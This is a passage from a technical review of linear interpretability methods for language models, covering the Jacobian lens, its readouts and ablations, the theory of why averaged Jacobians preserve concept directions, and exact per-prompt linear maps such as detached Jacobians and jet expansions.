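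The readouts also suggest that Claude works partly in English when it answers in another language. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its readout contained "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping these two English words for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long".

Nanda finds this less convincing than the arithmetic. A word and its translation probably have similar vectors, so swapping the English word may also partly swap the Chinese one. English tokens might have larger unembedding vectors, which would spread their scores more widely and put more of them at the top of the list. On balance, he still thinks the results suggest Claude represents things in English by default.

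### How concepts move through the network

A concept can affect a later step only if other components use it, and within one position these are mainly the MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues find that before 38 per cent depth, the MLPs amplify J-lens vectors about as much as random directions. The amplification then rises through the middle range to a tenfold peak and falls again in the final layers. At every depth, the MLPs amplify the directions that single neurons write to barely more than random ones. These figures are approximate because the researchers fed each direction into the MLP by itself, whereas in a normal run the MLP responds to the whole state.

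They also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. A J-lens vector was the best match for about 15 per cent of neurons before the middle range of layers and 60 to 65 per cent within it. In a related comparison using sparse autoencoder features, neurons' input weights matched J-space directions most often early in the middle range, and their output weights did so most often late in it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as ordinary ones. That figure describes connections, so it does not contradict the tenfold amplification.

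Between positions, attention heads do this job. To find heads whose fixed matrix, W_OV, is specialised for copying J-lens vectors, the researchers measured two things:

- **Gain:** the average size of W_OV v for J-lens vectors v, divided by the same average for random directions.
- **Label preservation:** whether the vector for a token, after multiplication by W_OV, is still closer to that token's vector than to any other. A head that turns "spider" into something closer to "ant" does badly on this measure. The researchers compare the result with the same measure for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

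The search selected the 1 per cent of heads in the middle range that did best on both. The same search for other sets of directions, including randomly rotated copies of the J-lens vectors, found much less specialised heads.

The researchers then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and checked how many of the original top 25 tokens remained in the readout. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent remained, compared with 86 per cent after zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

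Some loss from the readout was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen heads that carry J-lens vectors, so a test of the model's behaviour is more informative. They added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the hidden states of the user's message and asked the model what thought had been injected. The model named the right concept in 54 per cent of trials with all heads intact, and in 9 per cent with the selected heads removed. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate. The remaining heads therefore did not make up for the loss, even though transformers often have backup components.

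Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small shared store whose contents many specialised processes can use. They claim the two are similar in function but not in architecture, since a transformer has no recurrent loops within a forward pass.

### How much a readout contains

A typical middle-layer state has about 25 active J-lens vectors, which together account for at most 10 per cent of its variance. These vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 read the single word "shark" at the start of a list, its readout also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

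The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words were among the top 25 tokens at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read appeared, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Seeing "tiger" in the readout would therefore not be evidence that "tiger" had appeared in the list.

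When the list changed category, for example from animals to colours, the old words disappeared within a few items. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that the J-space can hold many tokens but only a few coherent ideas at a time.

Whether two ideas appear together in the readout also depends on the task. When the model was asked to think about two unrelated topics while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same position. When a sum replaced one of the topics, positions that showed either the topic or the sum showed the other only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. Adding a topic to the sum also reduced the share of trials in which the sum's answer reached the readout's top five anywhere in the text, from 95 to 72 per cent.

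Gurnee and colleagues checked which features of a sparse autoencoder point along a few J-lens vectors, to find out what lies outside the J-space. The share of features that did so peaked at about 15 per cent, excluding those that only promote the next word. Features outside the J-space were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as the variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

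### Counting without the word for a number

A model can also use information that a person could easily put into words without that information appearing in the readout. To continue a text whose lines break at a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of this kind with different tasks. They then repeated each task while swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. On one passage, the results were:

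| Task | Numbers in the readout | Result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern was the same across 11 passages. The model must have some form of the count to break the line correctly, so an empty readout does not show that it lacks the information. Bad J-lens vectors for numbers alone cannot explain the result, because the same swap changed the answer when the task was to report the count. The count seems to enter the J-space only when the model has to report it or use it for something new.

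A test involving grammar gave similar results. The researchers asked the model either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech, then gave it a passage that called for an adjective next. The model correctly supplied an adjective when asked for the word, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when it was asked for the part of speech. The passage was the same both times, so the question caused the difference in what the lens could decode.

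The experiment with Spanish passages showed the opposite case. "Spanish" was in the readout even while the model continued the text, although that task did not depend on it. Answers to questions about the language did depend on it, and replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed them on essentially every trial. The word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the country's currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

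Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the model was likely to output next, so that the ablation would mainly affect its internal reasoning. The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a given passage. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

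The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which computations will use the J-space. They list one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not need it, yet performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also fell below Haiku's level. Performance on school maths problems was much less affected when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

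## What averaging keeps and what it discards

Swapping concepts along J-lens vectors often changes the model's answer, so the averaged Jacobian must pick out some directions that the model uses. It isn't obvious why averaging preserves them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of them. For example, suppose the Jacobian passes on only the first coordinate in half of all texts and only the second in the other half. The average then passes on both at half strength, which the Jacobian doesn't do in any text.

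They also checked this on four open models, computing 768 Jacobians for each, from a middle layer to the last, on texts ranging from Wikipedia to recipes and contracts. The average matrix had visibly different singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main input directions, from the individual matrices.

### The argument for averaging

The argument's premise is that pushing a state slightly along a concept's direction makes words for that concept more likely, at the current position or a later one. In Nanda's Michael Jordan example, the gradient of the "basketball" score with respect to the state at "Jordan" should therefore line up with the direction for basketball.

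This premise fails for concepts without their own token, such as the number 22 in a model that splits numbers into digits. It also fails for information that the model uses but never outputs as words, because pushing along the direction that encodes it may not raise the score of any related word.

The next premise is that effects specific to one context cancel out in the average. If 1,000 texts each add an effect of size 1 in an unrelated direction, the average of these effects has a size of only about 0.03, while an effect of size 1 that all the texts share keeps its full size. However, a few very large Jacobians can dominate the average. If one text's Jacobian is 1,000 times as large as each of the others, it contributes about as much as all the others combined. Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed enough that the choice of averaging method matters.

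Cancellation can also remove effects that the model uses. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process each concept differently. If a concept's effect often reverses in this way, its average effect is small even though the model uses the concept every time.

The last premise is that many circuits share one direction for each concept, which therefore survives the averaging. Nanda compares this to well-organised code, where parts of a program exchange data through a common interface. Many names can lead the model to "basketball" and many later computations can use it, so it helps if they all use the same direction. But a concept that one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads doesn't need a shared direction, and the lens may miss it.

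None of this explains why the shared direction should be related to the output word. Nanda suggests that training solves a coordination problem, in which any direction would work as long as the circuits agree on it. Each training text may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction, but if these directions all have a small component towards the output word, those components add up over many texts while the rest cancel out. This conjecture is plausible, but the J-lens experiments don't test it.

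Even for a shared concept, the J-lens vector is only an estimate of the model's direction. Nanda expects the error to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the J-lens vector from a state leaves a remnant of the concept 60 per cent as long as the original. Removing more than the full amount can compensate, but it also pushes the state further along the part of the vector unrelated to the concept.

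### A derivative and a regression

Nanda explains the J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens by comparing a derivative with a linear regression. A regression predicts what the final state usually contains when the current state contains the concept of basketball, including related concepts that later layers usually add. A derivative measures how the final state would change if the current state contained slightly more of that concept. According to Nanda, such a small increase doesn't trigger the further processing that the full concept would, so the readout stays close to what the current state already contains.

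A toy model makes the difference concrete. Let c be 1 if a quiz question is about France and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if it asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. The residual stream carries c unchanged to the output, where it gives the score of "France". A later neuron adds

2 relu(c + q − 1.5)

to the score of "Paris". This is 1 if the question asks for the capital of France and 0 in every other case. Suppose that 10 per cent of questions are about France and that, independently, 80 per cent ask for a capital. For a state with c = 1, the two methods give:

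| | Score of "France" | Score of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged derivative | 1 | 0.16 |
| Regression on c | 1 | 0.8 |

The regression compares questions about France, where the neuron adds 0.8 on average, with other questions, where it adds nothing. The averaged derivative also includes the 92 per cent of questions for which the neuron is off, where the derivative is zero because a tiny push leaves the neuron off.

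The toy model also shows that Nanda's explanation is incomplete. A neuron that is already on passes on a small change in its input. In the 8 per cent of questions for which this neuron is on, a small increase in c raises "Paris" twice as fast as "France". The averaged derivative ranks "France" first only because the neuron is usually off. If 80 per cent of the questions were about France, the derivative for "Paris" would be 1.28, and the J-lens would skip ahead to the answer too. So the lens avoids skipping ahead partly because it uses derivatives and partly because it averages them over texts in which the later steps don't happen.

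This also helps to reconcile Nanda's account with Yan and colleagues' result that the averaged derivative equals the regression slope when, among other conditions, hidden states are normally distributed. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In the toy model, c is not normally distributed because most questions aren't about France. If most concepts are absent from most texts, as the sparse-autoencoder results suggest, the averaged derivative and the regression slope can differ considerably.

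### Changing the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5, measuring how many known intermediates each version recovered and how much the output changed when they ablated its directions. The versions performed similarly, so the lens doesn't depend on one particular choice, but the small differences give some clues about where its signal comes from.

One version of the J-lens uses only a state's effect on the output at its own position, and another uses only its effect on later positions. Nanda concludes from Anthropic's results that the current-position version recovers only slightly more than the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's advantage comes from future tokens. He adds that these tests may understate the value of the current-position version because they give no credit for finding an intermediate early. Anthropic's researchers report that this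 version gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers.

Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with the same six sets of prompts. Their recall score counts the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate is among the top 10 tokens. They also built lenses from only the position pairs with the largest Jacobians:

| Position pairs used | Recall, all six sets | Recall, multi-step facts | Recall, order of operations |
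|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |

On multi-step facts, using only later positions works as well as the full average, which fits the Michael Jordan example. On arithmetic, using only the effect at the same position works as well as the full average, and using only later positions works much worse, so the source of the signal seems to depend on the task. Yan and colleagues hoped that leaving out the same position would separate concepts from next-token predictions, but overall it weakened both. These results come from one model and 200 fitting examples, and they describe the paper as work in progress.

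Using only the largest 20 per cent of Jacobians improves recall overall, though not on multi-step facts. This suggests that many of the smaller Jacobians mainly add noise. Using only the largest 1 per cent is worse than using all of them, so those few do not contain all of the useful signal.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared taking the mean of each matrix entry with taking the median, which also gives evidence about heavy tails. A few enormous Jacobians can shift a mean a long way but barely affect a median, so the median should have worked better if those Jacobians were mostly noise. Instead, the mean recovered slightly more intermediates when the target was the penultimate layer. Including the last layer did not help, so that layer seems to contribute little to the concepts in the readout.

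In another version, the researchers held attention patterns fixed during the backward pass. Changing a state normally affects both what an attention head copies and which positions it attends to, but with the patterns fixed, only the first effect counts. Fixing them made little difference to recovery and sometimes increased the effect of ablation, so the lens doesn't seem to rely on changes in where the heads attend.

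The number of texts matters little. Gurnee and colleagues varied it from 1 to 1,000 and found only modest gains beyond 10. With 10 texts, the J-lens already beat the other lenses. Nanda considers a lens made from even one text respectable. One text provides thousands of position pairs, so many of the effects specific to one position can cancel out within it. Changing the type of text, or leaving out positions before punctuation and other structural tokens, did not meaningfully improve the lens.

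### Which directions survive

Ostrow and colleagues turn the informal argument into a theory of which directions the average preserves. Let K be the Jacobian for one context, meaning a text and a source position, and for one lag, meaning the number of tokens from the source to the target. Let G be the average of K over lags for one context, and J the average of G over contexts. Their lags start at 1, so unlike Anthropic's default, J omits the effect at the current position. For a direction v of length 1, they define three quantities:

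magnitude = mean of ‖Kv‖

lag coherence = mean of ‖Gv‖ / mean of ‖Kv‖

context coherence = ‖Jv‖ / mean of ‖Gv‖

Magnitude is the average size of the response to a small push along v. Lag coherence is 1 if the response points the same way at every later token, and lower if the responses partly cancel. Context coherence measures the same thing across contexts. Multiplying the three gives

‖Jv‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence.

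The averaged matrix therefore responds most strongly to directions that score well on all three together. Here are four simple cases:

| Effect of a push along v | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | ‖Jv‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1, always the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 2, reversed in a quarter of contexts | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Size 1, reversed at every other token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
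| Size 1, but only in 1% of contexts | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last row resembles a concept that only one rarely active circuit uses. Its effect is perfectly consistent, but the average nearly erases it.

The formula is an identity that holds for any collection of matrices, so it can't establish that language models have coherent directions. For a stronger result, Ostrow and colleagues assume that each Jacobian is the sum of a shared part, whose directions are the same in every context, and a context-specific remainder. They also assume that the remainder is typically no larger than M, the strongest shared response, and that remainders from different contexts overlap little. If η measures this overlap, the averaged remainder is at most √η M. For example, when η = 0.04, it is at most a fifth of M. Shared directions with responses much larger than this bound survive averaging, while weaker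 ones may be lost.

They tested the theory on a prediction task with three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of positions. The tokens reveal the variables only some of the time, so a model must remember them in between. At each step, a variable either continues its movement, with probability λ, or jumps to a random position. If p is the probability that a token reveals the variables and θ is the angle a variable moves per step, the predicted response of the averaged Jacobian is

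λr / |1 − r e^{iθ}|, where r = λ(1 − p).

This version ignores small random movements around the ring. With λ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.74 for a variable that stays still and 0.28 for one that moves to the opposite side at every step. An ideal predictor retains information about both equally well, but the second variable's effects on successive tokens partly cancel.

Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the task and checked whether the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order. It did when the variables differed in persistence. When they differed in speed, the order was right in every training run at the first layer tested and in all but one at the second. To vary context coherence, the researchers added a visible key that determined whether a token showed a variable's true value or its opposite. The order again matched the prediction, but the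 results were noisier, and the transformers treated the least coherent variable much more consistently across contexts than the ideal predictor did.

The theory also accounts for some of Anthropic's findings, though not equally well. Magnitude and coherence depend on derivatives, not on how much the hidden states vary, so a direction can survive averaging while explaining very little of the variance. This is compatible with the J-space's share of the variance being at most 10 per cent, but it would be equally compatible with 90 per cent. The theory also gives a reason to be careful about the persistence of middle-layer readouts, because the J-lens favours directions with steady effects on later tokens and so may favour topics over rapidly changing information such as syntax. This can't fully explain the persistence, which is much lower in the early and late layers even though the lens averages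 in the same way there.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for finding rapidly changing information, which multiply the Jacobian at lag τ by e^{−iωτ} before averaging. Setting ω = 0 gives their original average, while ω = π reverses the sign at every other token and would preserve the direction in the third row of the table. In their toy transformers, different values of ω picked out variables that change at different speeds. They have not yet applied these lenses to real language models.

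### Eigenvalues of layer Jacobians

The J-lens treats all the layers above a state as one matrix, while Fernando and Guitchounts study individual layers by calculating their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching or shrinking them.

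About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues in their three models are complex. They interpret this as a sign that layers mostly rotate information, but the figure alone is weak evidence. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has on average only about 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99 per cent are complex.

Their measure of self-alignment is more informative. It compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions in which the amplified signals appear. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, as in a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 for random directions in Llama and OLMo. The average scores were:

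| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B before training | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B after pretraining | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as dominated by rotation and the late layers as nearly symmetric. The OLMo results suggest that training causes much of the difference. The late layers are symmetric mainly because the residual stream passes the state on unchanged. When the researchers subtracted the identity matrix from Llama's Jacobians, self-alignment stayed below about 0.2 at every depth.

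This helps explain why the logit lens works badly on early states. If a layer reads information along one set of directions and writes it along another, applying the unembedding before that layer is unlikely to recover the information.

The same analysis helps explain the narrowing described earlier, in which small changes to early states reach the output along only a few directions. A matrix with rows (0, 0) and (5, 0) turns the state (1, 0) into (0, 5), amplifying it five times even though both of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. Fernando and Guitchounts separated this kind of one-way transfer between directions from the part of each layer that the eigenvalues describe. Removing the transfers raised the effective rank of Llama's full stack from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling them lowered it to 2.5. Replacing them with random matrices of the same size raised it to about 216, so the narrowing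 depends on how training arranges the transfers as well as on their size.

Such narrowing would greatly limit how much the J-lens vectors for different words could differ in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues find that the early vectors lie close to a small subspace, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token, without the rest of the text. They also calculated eigenvalues and self-alignment from a layer's average over 1,000 samples, and an average can have quite different properties from the matrices that go into it. When removing the transfers, they multiplied averaged layers, which is not the same as averaging the product of all the layers, as the J-lens does.

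### Comparing two lenses

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* warns that cosine similarity between J-lens matrices can be very misleading when used to measure how a lens changes during training or to check whether two implementations agree. Its author applied Jacobians from 24 training checkpoints to the same 32 random directions and compared the results. The randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the fully trained one, although it had learned nothing.

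The residual stream causes this similarity. For any direction v,

Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv.

The first term, v, is the same for every model, and only the second depends on what the layers do. Suppose two models have second terms that are as long as v and at right angles to v and to each other. The cosine similarity between the two models' sums is then 0.5, even though the similarity between their second terms is zero. Subtracting v before the comparison removes the shared term. For OLMo, this lowered the similarity between the untrained and trained models from 0.509 to 0.008.

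Small differences between lenses can come from sampling noise. Two lenses that the author fitted to the same checkpoint with different sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987, so lenses from two checkpoints could differ by that much even if the model had not changed.

A high cosine also doesn't guarantee similar readouts. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7 between roughly 38 and 58 per cent depth. Yet Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses seldom rank the same token first in this range, where the J-lens most often reveals concepts that the logit lens does not.

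## Exact linear maps for a single input

An averaged Jacobian can be wrong about any particular prompt. Other methods skip the averaging and compute a linear map that reproduces the model's computation exactly on one prompt. The map holds only for that prompt, so researchers must compute a new one whenever the text changes.

### Networks where the Jacobian is already exact

The toy network's Jacobian, multiplied by the state (2, 0), gives the true output, and the same is true of any network that consists only of matrices and relu functions, as long as no layer adds a constant, or bias. If we multiply the input of such a network by a positive number c, the output grows by the same factor:

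F(ch) = cF(h).

Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives J(ch)h = F(h), and setting c to 1 gives

J(h)h = F(h).

Each relu either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so for a given input the whole network is a product of matrices. The product stays the same until some neuron switches on or off. The toy network's matrix therefore gives the exact effect of any change that keeps h1 positive. Mohan and colleagues used this property in 2019 to study networks that remove noise from images.

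The equality fails when the neuron has a bias. Suppose it computes relu(h1 − 1) instead of relu(h1). At (2, 0), its value is 1, so the block adds (−1, 1) and the output is (1, 1), a tie between A and B. The neuron's slope is still 1, so the Jacobian is unchanged and J times (2, 0) is still (0, 2), which puts B well ahead. The Jacobian still predicts small changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input omits the constant (1, −1) that comes from the bias.

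Treating the bias as a third input that always equals 1 fixes this. The extended Jacobian has a column for the bias, which makes the product exact again, but part of the output is now attributed to the bias rather than the text. Many open language models avoid the problem because their linear layers have no biases.

### The detached Jacobian

Even without biases, a transformer's output does not scale in proportion to its input. Normalisation is the clearest example. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which is 3.54 for (3, 4), so the result is about (0.85, 1.13). It gives the same result for (6, 8). Because scaling up the input does not change the output, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian of this step by the input vector gives (0, 0).

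James Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* shows how to compute an exact linear map for a single input. In many open models, each nonlinear step has the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. If we hold A(x) at its value for the current prompt, the step becomes linear in the remaining x. Golden does this with stop-gradients, which make the software treat A(x) as a constant during the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, so the model's output stays the same. He calls the resulting matrix the detached Jacobian, after "detach", PyTorch's name for the operation.

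The stop-gradients go in three places:

| Step | Held constant | Still variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The divisor | The vector being divided |
| Attention | The attention weights | The vectors that the head copies |
| Activation function x·sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |

With the divisor fixed at 3.54, the normalisation step divides by a constant, and its Jacobian times (3, 4) gives the correct output, (0.85, 1.13). With the attention weights fixed, a head adds up vectors in fixed proportions. The sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1, is a gate that sets how much of x gets through, and fixing its value leaves a multiplication by a constant.

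The MLPs in Llama 3 have a slightly different gate. They compute two sets of numbers from the same state, pass the first set through x·sigmoid(x), and multiply the result by the second set. Golden holds the whole output of x·sigmoid(x) constant and lets only the second set vary.

After these changes, every step from the input embeddings to the final state is linear, so the model's output y is a sum with one term per input token:

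y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₙxₙ.

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and Jᵢ is the detached Jacobian of the output with respect to that embedding. Each Jᵢ multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt because the other tokens affect the attention weights, divisors and gates. Adding a word changes all the matrices.

Golden checked the sum on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In double-precision arithmetic, the length of the error was less than 10⁻¹³ of the length of the output. The ordinary Jacobian's result was far from the output on the same prompt. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The error shrinks as the precision rises, as it should if rounding is its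 only source.

For an eight-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B, computing all the matrices took about 10 seconds on one GPU. Longer prompts need a shortcut that finds only the strongest directions of each matrix. On Gemma 3 4B, this shortcut found the 16 strongest directions for prompts of up to 100 tokens.

### What the matrices contain

To find out what a detached Jacobian does, Golden uses the singular value decomposition to split it into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with its own singular value. He decodes the output directions with the unembedding and the input directions by finding the most similar token embeddings.

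For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions decode to words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and to words with no clear connection to the prompt.

The same analysis works for the output of each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which continues this prompt with "Golden", the early layers decode to nonsense. Later layers decode to words for bridges, then places around San Francisco, and then "Golden". This resembles the sequences that Anthropic found with the J-lens, and it comes from a map that is exact for the prompt. But the leading singular vectors may not be the directions that produced the output. Each output direction contributes its singular value multiplied by the embedding's component along the corresponding input direction. If a token's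 embedding is at right angles to the leading input direction, the leading output direction therefore adds nothing, however large its singular value.

Golden also measured how many directions matter, using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single direction dominates it. In Llama, this first token marks the beginning of the text and is not a word.

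Directions with small singular values can still matter when the stable rank is low. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 3,000 of 0.01 has a stable rank of 1.3, but an embedding with only a small component in the leading direction could get most of its output through the other 3,000. Fernando and Guitchounts found a similar concentration in the ordinary Jacobian of Llama 3.1 8B, although they used a different measure of rank.

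The weaker directions sometimes decode to related words in other languages. For "The fresh bread smelled", one of Qwen's output directions decoded to English and Chinese words for smelling and fragrance. Golden counts 38 such phrases out of 100 and describes this as multilingual reasoning. Nanda's objection to the English words in Claude's readouts applies here too, since one direction could decode to both languages just because a word and its translation have similar vectors.

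### Steering with a saved matrix

Golden also uses the detached Jacobian to change what a model writes. He computes it at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model would continue with "Bridge". He then gives the model a new phrase, multiplies its embeddings by the saved matrices, and blends the result into the model's own state at that layer:

new state = λ · (own state) + (1 − λ) · (saved matrices × new embeddings).

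The number λ sets the strength of the intervention. Qwen 3 8B normally continued "Here is a painting of the" with a remark about two people beside a building. With the intervention, it described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a trip to Arizona that included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B wrote about going to New York to see a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

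These results are three pilot examples, without a success rate or a comparison with other methods, though Golden takes them as validation that the matrices capture meaning. If a single output direction dominates the saved matrix, as it does for the first token at the end of the network, multiplying almost any embedding by the matrix gives roughly the same vector. The intervention would then just add a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to the state, which is ordinary steering. A natural control would be to add the model's state from the original phrase instead. If that worked equally well, the matrix would be unnecessary.

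### Exactness and prediction

A matrix that reproduces one output is easy to find. In the original toy network, without the bias, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) turns (2, 0) into (0, 2) as exactly as the Jacobian does, but it wrongly implies that h2 has no effect on the score of B. The error of 10⁻¹³ therefore confirms that Golden's algebra and code are right, but not that the matrices describe how the output would respond to a change.

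The function x·sigmoid(x) illustrates the difference. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so the value of the function is 1.762. Holding the sigmoid constant gives a slope of 0.881. The true derivative is 1.091, because increasing x also opens the gate further. The table compares the two slopes, first multiplied by x to reproduce the value at 2, then used to predict the value after a move to x = 1 or x = 0:

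| | Slope | Slope times 2 | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate held constant | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 0 |
| True derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | 0.671 | −0.420 |
| Correct value | | 1.762 | 0.731 | 0 |

The detached slope reproduces the current value but overestimates the value at 1 by 0.15. The derivative does not reproduce the current value, but its prediction at 1 is off by only 0.06. On a graph, the derivative is the slope of the tangent at x = 2, and the detached slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the same point. The tangent is more accurate for small changes in the input, while the line from the origin is exact if the input drops to zero.

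The detached Jacobian can predict the effect of removing an input from one neuron but not from a whole model, because removing one token changes the frozen factors for the others. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens that carry the values 4 and 2, so its output is 3. The detached map attributes 2 of this to the first token and 1 to the second, so it predicts an output of 1 without the first token. In fact, the head would put all its weight on the second token and output 2.

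Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where he computed it, and would be very different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens, never points in between. That is a fair answer when the aim is to explain an output the model has already produced. But researchers who swap a word in the prompt or edit a hidden state are asking about a different input, and they can't use the matrices from the original input to predict the result.

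There is also more than one exact way to divide an output among the input words. A neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two factors. Suppose that on "Nobel Peace" the first factor is 2 × sigmoid(2), or about 1.762, where the 2 comes from "Nobel", and the second factor is 3 and comes from "Peace". The neuron's value is then about 5.28. Golden holds the first factor constant, so his map attributes all 5.28 to "Peace". Holding the sigmoid and the second factor constant instead would attribute all of it to "Nobel". Both maps reproduce the neuron's value exactly, even though its value depends on both words. Some averaged lenses also use stop-gradients, with different rules for dividing such products.

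### Splitting the computation into paths

The detached Jacobian gives one matrix per token but doesn't separate the routes by which that token affected the output. Elhage and colleagues had already done this in 2021 for small transformers that have attention but no MLPs. They also froze the attention weights, which makes such a model linear if one leaves out normalisation. For a model with one layer, the logits at position t are then

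W_U x_t + Σ a_ts W_U W_OV x_s,

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions s up to t. W_OV is a head's fixed matrix and a_ts is the weight that the head gives to position s. The first term depends only on the current token, so it amounts to a table of which words tend to follow which. Each of the other terms gives the effect of one token through one head. With two layers, there are also paths that go through a head in each.

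This path expansion is easy to interpret because W_U W_OV doesn't depend on the text. Only the attention weights do, and the expansion takes them as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Methods that trace one feature to another often freeze attention for the same reason and have the same limitation.

MLPs make it harder to separate the paths. If a relu receives 3 from the embedding and −2 from an earlier layer, its output is relu(1) = 1. Applying relu to each part separately gives 3 and 0, which do not add up to 1. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, deal with this using jets, which are Taylor polynomials treated as functions. The jet of order k of a function f at a centre c is

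f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + …,

continued up to the kth power of x − c. The researchers take one jet centred on each part of the input and combine them using weights that are at least zero and add up to 1.

In the example, the parts 3 and −2 sum to 1. The first-order jet of relu at 3 is 3 + (x − 3), which equals 1 at x = 1. The jet at −2 is zero everywhere, so giving all the weight to the first jet recovers the correct output. If the parts were 2 and −3, their sum would be negative, and the second jet would need all the weight. Chen and colleagues show that networks whose only nonlinearity is relu have an exact first-order expansion of this kind for almost every input. However, the right weights can depend on the input, as they do in this example.

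For a network with two blocks, the expansion has two steps. The second block receives the embedding plus the first block's output, so the researchers first split the second block's output into two parts, one centred on each of those terms. They then do the same for the final normalisation and unembedding, which now receive four terms. This gives four paths from the input to the logits. The paths follow the same routes as in the Jacobian of a two-block network, but each is a function from tokens to logits. In deeper networks, researchers can expand only the paths that interest them.

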